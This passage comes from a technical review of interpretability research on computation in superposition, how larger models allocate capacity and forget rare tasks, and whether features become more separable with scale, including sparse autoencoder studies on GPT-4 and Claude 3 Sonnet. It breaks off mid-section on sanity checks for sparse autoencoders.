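The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. The best-known test is a network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 100 rarely active inputs and 50 hidden neurons, and it must compute the ReLU of every input. The obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. The ignored inputs then have an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

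Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stores its inputs along fixed random directions, which overlap slightly, and a connection that bypasses the neurons carries these overlaps to the output. As a result, the neurons have to fit

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on rarely active inputs. A network already trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. The advantage also grew with the strength of the mixing, up to a point, and the neurons mostly used the 50 strongest directions of the mixing.

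These results make it unlikely that the original network computed all 100 functions, but Bhagat and colleagues didn't work out its full mechanism. A solution they built from M alone showed a similar pattern of errors but had a higher loss. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs and have no error bars.

A later experiment did produce sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. (Heimersheim also co-wrote the critique.) The fourth power gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. An error of 1 on one output and 0 on another produces about the same loss as two errors of 0.7 when squared, but about twice the loss when raised to the fourth power. Handling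 half the inputs perfectly and ignoring the others therefore becomes a poor solution.

With squared error, the network still ignored half the inputs, but with the fourth power of the error it computed all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then 28 times lower than that of the solution with 50 perfect outputs. The same happened for every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that this network uses a code much like the random codes in the theory. Each input activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 inputs. When they copied one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the strongest output always switched to the one for the second input. A simplified description of the network, consisting of the list of combinations and three numbers, gave a loss only 13 percent higher than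 the trained network's. The network's outputs are approximate because it makes them all somewhat too small, which limits interference.

So a trained network can compute more functions than it has neurons, but whether it does depends on the loss. Language models minimise −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, rather than either of these losses. Because −log p rises without limit as p approaches zero, it also penalises severe failures heavily. Neither study tests whether training on −log p leads to the same kind of sharing.

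The loss has the same effect at different widths. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons and calculated how many features can be active before a linear readout can fail to recover one of them. In the worst case, networks trained on squared error could fail with a single active feature. When networks were trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the threshold rose from 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. But their advantage over untrained random codes shrank from 42 to 18 percent, so most of the improvement with width did not require training.

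For ANDs, the results are more mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, some settings led networks trained on the all-pairs task to learn simple two-valued weights that solve it. In other settings, the networks learned purely additive approximations or didn't change their first layer. *Compressed Computation* (2025) restricts the number of neurons on the same task but allows many parameters, and its networks don't approach Adler and Shavit's limits.

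A low average error can also hide frequent failures, as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out. If a layer has a million outputs and each is wrong for one input in 100,000, the error rate is tiny, but the average input still produces 10 wrong outputs. The paper adds that having far more features than dimensions is consistent with several mechanisms, so counting dimensions can't show that a layer computes in superposition. Tests like the one that moved activation values from one set of neurons to another are more informative, but they require knowing which neurons each feature uses.

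## Whether added size goes to new concepts or to old ones

A larger model could use its extra capacity to learn things that the smaller model left out, or to represent in more detail what the smaller model already knew. The limits on storage and computation don't determine which it does. In the quantisation model the extra capacity goes to new skills, and in the interference account it goes to existing features. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple network whose extra capacity goes to both, and proposes an explanation of how training divides it.

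### Ranking features by usefulness

The network has to learn several regression tasks at once, and each example comes with a label for its task. The answer to a task depends on several features of the input, some of which explain more of the variance in the answer than others. No two tasks share a feature. The network compresses the input into m numbers, where m is its width, and a separate readout for each task computes the answer from them.

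Every step is linear, so the network gains nothing by squeezing several features into one dimension. The best it can do is to give m features a dimension each and drop the rest. Dropping a feature costs the variance that the feature explains, but only when its task comes up. Each dropped feature therefore adds its utility to the average loss:

utility = frequency of the task × variance the feature explains

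The loss is lowest when the network keeps the m features with the greatest utility. Huang and colleagues prove that mixing features can't give a lower loss.

Suppose one task supplies 95 percent of the examples and another supplies 5 percent, and each task's features explain variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05 and ranks fifth overall, so a network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. The rare task's second feature has a utility of 0.0125 and ranks tenth, behind eight of the common task's features.

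| Width (m) | Common-task features | Rare-task features | Common-task variance unexplained | Rare-task variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 3% | 17% |

Extra width thus goes to both new concepts and finer detail in old ones. Increasing the width from 5 to 10 adds four features for the common task and one for the rare task, and the common task accounts for 89 percent of the fall in average loss. In very wide networks, the common task has about 4.4 times as many features as the rare task, which is the square root of the 19-fold difference in frequency. The rare task gets 19 percent of the dimensions, although it supplies only 5 percent of the examples.

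Widening this network gives each task more dimensions, but each feature it keeps always has exactly one. Capacity per concept therefore grows with width if a concept means a task, but not if it means a feature. Width might also give more room to features that share a dimension, but this network can't show that effect because it is linear.

The ranking also explains why complex tasks need larger networks. Two tasks can be equally frequent and have the same total variance, but the first may have a single feature and the second ten equal ones. Each of the ten then has a tenth of the single feature's utility, and the network needs all ten to solve the second task.

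Huang and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the losses matched the ranking's predictions for several distributions of task frequency. In the simplest version, each task has one feature, so a network should need a width of 10 to learn the tenth most common task. Results from networks of 17 widths matched this rule to within the spacing between widths. When the rarer tasks were also more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which tasks were learned as width increased, but utility still did. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 didn't improve performance on the tasks that the network had left out.

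If language models also work down a common list, models of different sizes should acquire skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters throughout training on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order. The agreement disappeared when they measured accuracy relative to each model's own best score. The models usually learned tasks that combined several skills after the component skills, so the shared order may reflect which skills depend on others as well as which are most useful.

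### Frequency thresholds for facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, had already applied similar reasoning to bits instead of dimensions. They compare a fully trained model to someone packing a knapsack of limited size with the most valuable items. The value of a bit is the amount by which storing it lowers the average loss. For a random fact, this is proportional to how often the fact appears. For ordinary web text, it falls as the model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text above its floor falls as 1/P^β, the value of a little more capacity falls as 1/P^(1+β). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold that falls at the same rate:

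threshold frequency ∝ 1/P^(1+β)

Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing invented biographies into web text at varying frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model with twice the parameters can learn facts that appear a little less than half as often.

If many facts are equally frequent, they all cross the threshold at about the same model size, and recall jumps. In one mixture, biographies of 320,000 people made up a fifth of the training data. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. If a biography carries about 50 bits, as in the experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li, the whole set needs 16 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 140 million bits, so the biographies would have fitted, but on this account the capacity was better used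 for web text.

Discarding some facts can therefore help. In an experiment with 1.28 million biographies and a 410-million-parameter model, keeping 56 percent of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 40 percent, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Keeping 62.5 percent left accuracy near zero. The linear growth in stored facts that earlier studies measured thus applies to models trained on facts alone. Growth can be very different when facts are a small share of a large mixture.

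### Forgetting between sightings

The knapsack account describes the best possible weights, but training has to find them from examples that may be thousands of steps apart. In between, nearly every update comes from common tasks. A task's gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly improve it, depends on what the network still gets wrong. For the regression network, Huang and colleagues prove that

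size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2√(λ × unexplained variance)

where λ is the greatest utility of any common feature, and the unexplained variance counts each task by its frequency. Cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter halves the limit. A wide network can fit the common tasks so well that their gradients become weak. They then stop overwriting what the network has learned about a rare task before the next rare example arrives.

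This is only an upper limit, and the gradient can vanish for other reasons. A network of width 4 that has settled on the four best features of the common task gets no average gradient from that task, although 13 percent of the task's variance remains unexplained. Whether the network learns the rare task depends on whether the common task reverses the slight turns towards the rare feature that rare examples cause in the network's directions. At width 4, it does so on average, because the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.059 and the rare feature has 0.05. At width 5, the weakest common feature would have a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature takes its place.

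The pull can erase a rare example quickly. Huang and colleagues work out the extreme case of a network with a single direction that two tasks have to share. Each common example shrinks a small tilt towards the rare task by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. After n common examples, the share that remains is about

e^(−2ηn)

With a step size of 0.001, that is 14 percent after 1,000 common examples.

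To isolate forgetting, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for a fixed number of steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. This batch of 512 examples included about 20 from the rare task after a gap of 64 steps, and about 390 after the longest gap, 1,280 steps. Narrow networks learned a little from each such batch but forgot it before the next one, while wide networks retained enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced what all the networks had learned by the end of training, but the effect was far stronger in narrow ones, some of which learned the task only when the gaps were short.

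The rare features had the same utility whatever the gap, so the ranking can't explain this difference. Forgetting may not explain all of it either. The training method limits the size of each step, so 390 examples in one batch change the weights less than they would one at a time. Longer gaps could therefore reduce learning as well as increase forgetting. The direct evidence for forgetting is the measured decay between injections, which was much faster in narrow networks.

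The *Hubble* experiments did not establish whether their larger model learned more from each copy of a text or forgot less between copies. The regression networks show that increasing width alone can slow forgetting.

### Interference between gradients and between activations

The activations of overlapping features can interfere whenever a model processes a token, but gradients interfere only during training. This happens when an update for one example changes the model's output for another, and the change stays in the weights.

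A single layer shows how the two are related. The layer multiplies an activation vector by a matrix of weights. Let a₁ and a₂ be the activation vectors for a rare and a common example, and let g₂ describe how the common example's loss depends on the layer's output. A training step of size η on the common example changes the layer's output for the rare one by

−η × (a₁ · a₂) × g₂

Training on the common example does not disturb the rare one if their activation vectors are at right angles, or if the model already predicts the common example so well that g₂ is close to zero. Greater width can help with both conditions, because random vectors overlap less in more dimensions and a wider network fits common examples better. The limit on the common tasks' gradient concerns the second condition.

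Either kind of interference can occur without the other. In the trained regression network, the remaining features are at right angles, so they don't disturb each other's readings, yet the network may have lost the rare task during training. Features can also overlap heavily without being forgotten. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a series of artificial tasks while replaying some old examples. Features that were active less often overlapped more, but the network did not always forget them. Forgetting was worst for features with both short vectors and a lot of overlap, while features with long vectors mostly survived despite the overlap.

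### Planting rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained five models from scratch on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, using the design of OLMo, an open model family. Their nominal sizes are 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The four larger models all have 16 layers and differ mainly in width, which rises from 192 to 4,096.

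The training text also included examples of two invented tasks. Each task uses 100 randomly chosen tokens to stand for the numbers from 0 to 99, but the model isn't told which token stands for which number. In the comparison task, the model reads two of these tokens and predicts a token that indicates whether the first number is smaller. In the addition task, it predicts the token for the sum of the two numbers, dropping any hundreds, so that 70 and 50 give 20. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, and a model can do well on those only if it has learned how the tokens relate to one another.

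The tasks appeared at rates from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ examples per token. The lowest rate was one example in every ten batches, or one per 42 million tokens, so each of the 5,000 training pairs came up about once in 210 billion tokens.

Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also did well on the test pairs. On the addition task, only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking. Timing also mattered, as it did in the regression experiments. When the researchers planted the comparison examples in groups up to 100 batches apart, longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task, even though the total number of examples was the same.

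The effect of size on the comparison task depended on how rare the task was. With ten or more examples per batch, models of different sizes had about the same loss on the task when they had the same loss on ordinary text, though larger models needed less data to reach that point. With one example per batch, larger models did better on the task at the same loss on ordinary text, and the smaller models stopped improving on it one after another.

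Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models had represented the hidden numbers. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another input, the model's answer changed accordingly 96 percent of the time. For addition, they counted wave-like patterns across the 100 numbers, which trained networks are known to use for such sums. Larger models learned both kinds of feature faster. However, they tested the effect of size on the comparison task at ten examples per batch, a frequency at which size affects only the speed of learning, so the result provides little evidence about whether small models can learn the task when it is rarer.

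Last, the researchers measured how closely the actual gradients matched the direction in which the weights should move to improve the task. They planted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and estimated this direction from all 10,000 pairs. They measured the match only for the first-layer neurons most involved in the task. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

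| Model | Whole batch, when the task appears | Tokens unrelated to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Fluctuates widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the smallest of the three models, ordinary text kept pushing the task's neurons along the direction that mattered for the task, while in the largest it hardly moved them along that direction. This supports the claim that gradients interfere less in larger models, but doesn't establish why. These similarities ignore the length of a gradient, and the regression theory predicts that the common tasks' gradients get shorter. Geometry would also be expected to produce some of the change. If the analysis used the same number of neurons in each model, raising the width from 192 to 2,048 should shrink chance overlaps by a factor of about 3.3, and the measured spread fell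 by a factor of about 4.5. The average of 0.10 is also positive, so ordinary text on average pushed the 20-million-parameter model towards the task. The measurement shows that ordinary text disturbed the task's neurons, but not that it undid what the model had learned.

### Expressivity and sample efficiency

In the regression experiments, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that each network could learn in isolation. This ruled out limited expressivity, meaning that no setting of a small network's weights could solve the rare tasks, as the reason for its failures. Small language models could also learn the comparison task when it was frequent enough. Expressivity still matters in a broader sense, because a narrow network can't represent all the tasks at once and has to leave some out.

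Another possibility is that larger models are only more sample-efficient, so smaller ones would catch up with more data. The scaling law suggests that this is true up to a point. In the fit to the Chinchilla models, the loss above the floor is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with model size and one that shrinks with the amount of training data. Unlimited data would remove the second term, which is about 1.2 times the first in a model whose computing budget is split optimally between size and data. So a small model with unlimited data could match an optimally trained model about 10 times its size, but not a larger one. Huang and colleagues make this argument with exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.51 for data, which differ from the published ones but lead to a similar conclusion. They acknowledge that the law may fail when data are unlimited, which is why they also ran the regression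 networks for a million steps.

The evidence that sample efficiency is not the whole explanation is weaker for language models. At one comparison example per batch, larger models reached a lower task loss even with the same amount of computation, and the smaller models' loss had levelled off. But the study did not include models trained far beyond the usual amount of data, models with more than 4 billion parameters, or tasks much rarer or much more common than those models learn from ordinary text. It varied task complexity only in the regression experiments. Huang and colleagues regard expressivity, sample efficiency and retention as complementary explanations.

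Changing how a model is trained can also reduce forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models mainly on English and then on Spanish. During the second stage, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated, a form of replay. A 6-million-parameter model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, the same kind of model could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. In further experiments with models that had reached the same loss before the second stage, larger ones forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

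Making a task more frequent has a similar effect to replay, and Huang and colleagues suggest it may teach a model a rare task more efficiently than making the model larger. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's share from 5 to 15 percent moves its first feature from fifth place to third, so a network of width 4 would learn it. The same network would then keep three features of the common task instead of four.

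## Whether larger models have more separable features

The larger OLMo models learned rarer planted tasks than the smaller ones, but learning more concepts doesn't necessarily mean separating them better. A larger model could add concepts whose representations overlap, or it could represent the same concepts with less overlap. Studies of model size disagree about which happens, largely because they test different things.

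### What counts as separable

One way to test separability is to check whether a few neurons are enough to tell if a concept is present. Another is to measure how much the directions of different concepts overlap. The most demanding test is to change one concept inside the model and check whether the model still processes the other concepts as before.

A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Features at right angles don't overlap, but if their directions aren't aligned with the neurons, no single neuron identifies any of them. The overlapping "cat" and "happy" features from the earlier example can be read without error, but only along suitable directions. If a later layer instead reads along the stored directions, which are 60 degrees apart, adding 1 unit of "cat" also raises the reading for "happy" by ½. So whether researchers can change one concept alone depends on both how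 the layer stores it and how later layers read it.

Researchers may be able to read a concept from a model even if it plays no part in the model's behaviour. For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

Width alone improves the results of these tests. A wider network has more neurons to choose from, random directions in it overlap less, and even its untrained layers make combinations of features easier to read. Better separation in a larger model is therefore informative only if it exceeds what chance would produce at the same width.

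### Concepts in single neurons

The best-known comparison is now a few years old. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only a limited number of neurons, to detect more than 100 features. These ranged from capital letters to the programming language of a file and the occupation of a person. The limit varied from 256 neurons down to 1, and the score was

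F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it detects.

On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some simple text features, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations.

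Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. Rare features may get a neuron of their own only in larger models, whereas even small models have learned the common ones. Other features may split. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. No single neuron in the larger model detects all words in capitals, so the larger model scores lower on that feature even though it makes finer distinctions.

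Part of the average gain could also come from having more neurons to choose from. The smallest model has about 12,000 and the largest about 524,000. If neurons' usefulness for detecting a feature followed the same bell curve in both models, the best neuron would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average in the smaller model and 4.7 in the larger.

A high score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic either. One neuron scored above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on such titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score. A layer can also separate a concept well without any monosemantic neurons. In an early layer of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, three neurons responded to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations distinguished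 the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

They also found that setting one French-detecting neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. After similar experiments, *Learning from Emergence* (2023) suggested that larger models may be less monosemantic. But the effect could shrink this much without larger models being less monosemantic. It fell by a factor of 40 while the number of neurons rose by a factor of 43, as one would expect if a fixed share of the neurons handled French and each was as specific as before.

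Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tested the idea more directly on six Pythia models from the same size range. They picked 1,000 random neurons in each and scored how unusual a neuron's output z was for each input:

score = (z − average output)² / variance of the output

Each neuron was matched to the labelled feature, such as one of nine languages, for which it had the highest average score. The difference between its scores for that feature and its scores for all inputs shrank as models grew, on all three datasets tested. The typical neuron in a larger model therefore responds less distinctively to these labels.

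This result is compatible with the one from sparse probes, because Gurnee and colleagues looked for the best neurons, while Wang and colleagues sampled neurons at random. A larger model can have a few excellent French detectors among many more neurons that have nothing to do with language. The labels are also coarse. A neuron that responded only to cooking terms in every language would get a low score on the language data despite being monosemantic. A falling score could therefore mean neurons have become more specialised in things the labels don't cover.

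*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found, by contrast, that small artificial networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, and that many neurons became monosemantic even before neurons outnumbered features. But the number of features in these networks is fixed. A language model with more neurons may also learn more features, so the number of features per neuron may not fall.

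### Overlap between words, contexts and facts

Two concepts can become harder to tell apart while finer distinctions within them become clearer. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers with widths of 64, 128 and 256 to translate sentences into formal expressions such as database queries. They measured disentanglement by comparing the distribution of activation vectors for one label with the distribution for all other labels. A value of 0 means the two distributions are the same, and values near 1 mean they hardly overlap.

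Wider models were less disentangled by word and by part of speech, but more disentangled by bigram (a pair of neighbouring words). For example, a wider model might separate "green" in "green tea" more clearly from "green" in "green energy". The vectors for "green" would then be more spread out and could overlap more with those for other words. The wider models also did better on both of the study's tasks. Among ten runs of the middle-sized model, those whose bigrams were more disentangled did better on unfamiliar combinations of words (correlation of 0.65).

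The measure may account for part of the greater entanglement by word, because it compares the vectors one entry at a time and averages the results. Suppose the vectors for two words are 4 standard deviations apart on average, with the difference spread evenly over all entries. The words then differ by 0.5 standard deviations in each entry at width 64, but by only 0.25 at width 256. The measured disentanglement would fall even though the whole vectors were just as easy to tell apart. The same effect would lower the value for bigrams too, so the rise for bigrams is the more convincing result.

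Conklin and Smith offer a similar idea to explain what the models are doing. A wider model can use more entries and distinguish fewer levels in each, which makes its representations more resistant to noise. Morse code similarly needs more symbols per message than the alphabet does, but telling a dot from a dash is easier than telling 26 letters apart.

For facts, overlap has a direct effect on how well researchers can change one without disturbing others. Several editing methods treat a matrix in the feedforward network as a store that returns a value for each activation vector. In Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, the change that editing fact i causes in the output for fact j is the intended change multiplied by

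p = (aᵢᵀ C⁻¹ aⱼ) / (aᵢᵀ C⁻¹ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activation vectors that retrieve the two facts, and C describes how the entries of such vectors vary together. If p is 0, the edit does not affect fact j. If p is 0.1, a tenth of the change spills over to fact j. This spillover accumulates, and models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits.

Hu and colleagues calculated p, a measure of how much two facts overlap inside a model, for many pairs of facts in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to 0 and a few were much larger, but the values moved closer to 0 as models grew. Editing one fact should therefore disturb other facts less in a larger model.

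Hu and colleagues also think this lower overlap explains why larger models answer factual questions better. Their measurements don't show that, because random vectors also overlap less as width grows. The inner layer of the feedforward network has 2,048 neurons in the smallest Pythia model and 16,384 in the one with 6.9 billion parameters, which would reduce the overlap between random vectors by a factor of 2.8. The same objection applies to the overlaps that *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* measured in output layers.

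### How a sparse autoencoder works

Labels restrict a study to concepts that researchers thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activation vectors, without labels. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, an encoder takes an activation vector x and calculates a value for each of n latents. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the active latents' directions:

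z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x′ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts both matrices and the constant vector b to minimise the squared error between x and x′. For example, a layer of width 2,304 might have a dictionary of 73,728 latents, with 160 active for each token. Other versions let any number of latents be active but penalise the sum of their values, or learn a threshold for each latent.

Limiting the number of active latents to k may make the dictionary meaningful. If k were close to the width of the layer, almost any set of directions could rebuild the vector. To keep the error low with few active latents, training has to find directions that occur often in the model's activations. Researchers hope these are the features the model uses.

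Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found separable features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an unlimited dictionary, with only one latent active at a time, could store a separate direction for every possible activation vector. Its error would be zero, but it would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

### What larger dictionaries find

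Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, measured as a share of the error from always guessing the average vector. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 42 percent for 131,072 latents, 30 percent for 16.8 million, and 20 percent for an unlimited number. They suggest that the remaining 20 percent comes from structures that aren't sparse or from unstructured noise.

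Estimates of how much of a model's behaviour a dictionary preserves depend heavily on the measure used. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with their largest dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation. A more common measure compares this loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing the vectors with zeros, and the same dictionary scores 98.2 percent on it.

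In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

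To see which concepts had a latent, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt that named a concept and looked at the five most active latents. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether the description specifically matched the concept. The study covered 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables). How often a concept appeared in text largely determined whether it had a latent. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

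| Latents | Dead | Live | 1 divided by the number of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | One in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | One in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | One in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A missing latent therefore doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. The dictionaries were trained on text that resembled the model's own training text, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a rare concept was missing because the model represented it weakly or because the dictionary's training text contained too few examples of it.

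### Dictionaries for models of different sizes

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet differ in size, but all were trained on the same model. Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a series of models of different sizes with the same design as GPT-4. With 32 active latents, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

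The result may mean that larger models have more features, but there are other explanations. If a larger model has more features active at once, a limit of 32 leaves out more of them. Larger models also have wider activation vectors, and 32 directions would capture a smaller share of a wider vector even if it were pure noise. The result shows that larger models are harder to compress into a few latents, but that doesn't mean their features are less separable.

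By contrast, *SAIF* (2025) found interpretable latents for instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French, more easily in larger models. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion parameters, a dictionary of 16,000 latents gave almost no interpretable ones for a prompt that worked with 65,000. In two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, even the smallest dictionaries worked well. A larger model could represent instructions more strongly and still have activations that are harder to reconstruct as a whole, because they also contain more information about other things. But SAIF covers only one kind of concept, and the models differ in more than size.

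*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using the same 300 sentences, the same pipeline and a dictionary of 16,000 latents for each model. It measured how much the latents of two sentences overlap when the sentences share a script, a meaning or a wording. The baseline overlap between randomly paired sentences was nearly identical in the three models. This suggests that model size has little effect on how distinct the latents for unrelated sentences are. However, a dictionary of fixed size may leave more of a larger model unexplained, and it can only show overlap in the part it captures.

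*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe latents in words, found that the quality of the descriptions varied much more between layers in Gemma 2 27B than in Gemma 2 9B. In both models, quality dipped in the middle layers. The paper suggests that larger models may divide concepts more or less finely than smaller ones, but it tested only three layers of the 27B model and leaves the explanation to future work.

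Differences between dictionaries can easily look like differences between models. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), the smallest of three language models also had the largest dictionary for its width, with 64 latents per dimension. The paper mentions both as possible reasons for that model's unusual results, but its data can't separate them. Models from different developers are also hard to compare because the available dictionaries are often of different types. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, uses dictionaries with learned thresholds for Gemma and dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents for Qwen and Llama. Even within one type, the effect of the sparsity setting is hard to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared 88 dictionary configurations and found that allowing more active latents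 went with higher monosemanticity scores in some but not in others.

### Why counting latents does not count concepts

If one model needed 10 million latents and another 100 million to reach the same error, the second wouldn't necessarily have 10 times as many concepts, because one concept can be divided among several latents, which is called splitting. Of three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The larger dictionaries also contained a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest dictionary. A larger dictionary thus both adds new concepts and splits old ones, and the total number of latents doesn't show how much of the increase comes from each.

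A latent can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept, a problem that Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that begin with L and another for "lion". Reconstructing the vector for "lion" would normally take both. If the "lion" latent also includes the direction for the letter, one latent is enough, and training favours this solution because it encourages the use of few latents. The L latent then does not activate for "lion", although the model still represents the letter. A researcher who relied on the L latent would wrongly conclude that the concept was missing.

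In a narrow dictionary, by contrast, one latent can mix features that often occur together, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. If larger models have more features, a dictionary of fixed size has fewer latents per feature, so a larger model's features could appear less separable only because the dictionary mixes them.

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different latents, depending on their random starting weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can behave alike without learning reproducible latents. Finding different latents in a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless the latents differ more than they do between repeated runs on one model.

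Some concepts don't correspond to single directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which a model may represent together in a shared space because their cyclic order matters. If the days form a circle, they need only two dimensions, but a dictionary could divide the circle among seven latents or any other number. Monday and Tuesday would also overlap because the model has to represent that they are neighbours, so less overlap isn't necessarily better for related concepts like these.

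A dictionary's reconstructions can contain a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. Other concepts may be in the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35 percent of the variation for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

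A dictionary can also score well without having learned the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They put 3,200 features with random directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four types of dictionary with 3,200 latents each. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction closely matched the feature's.

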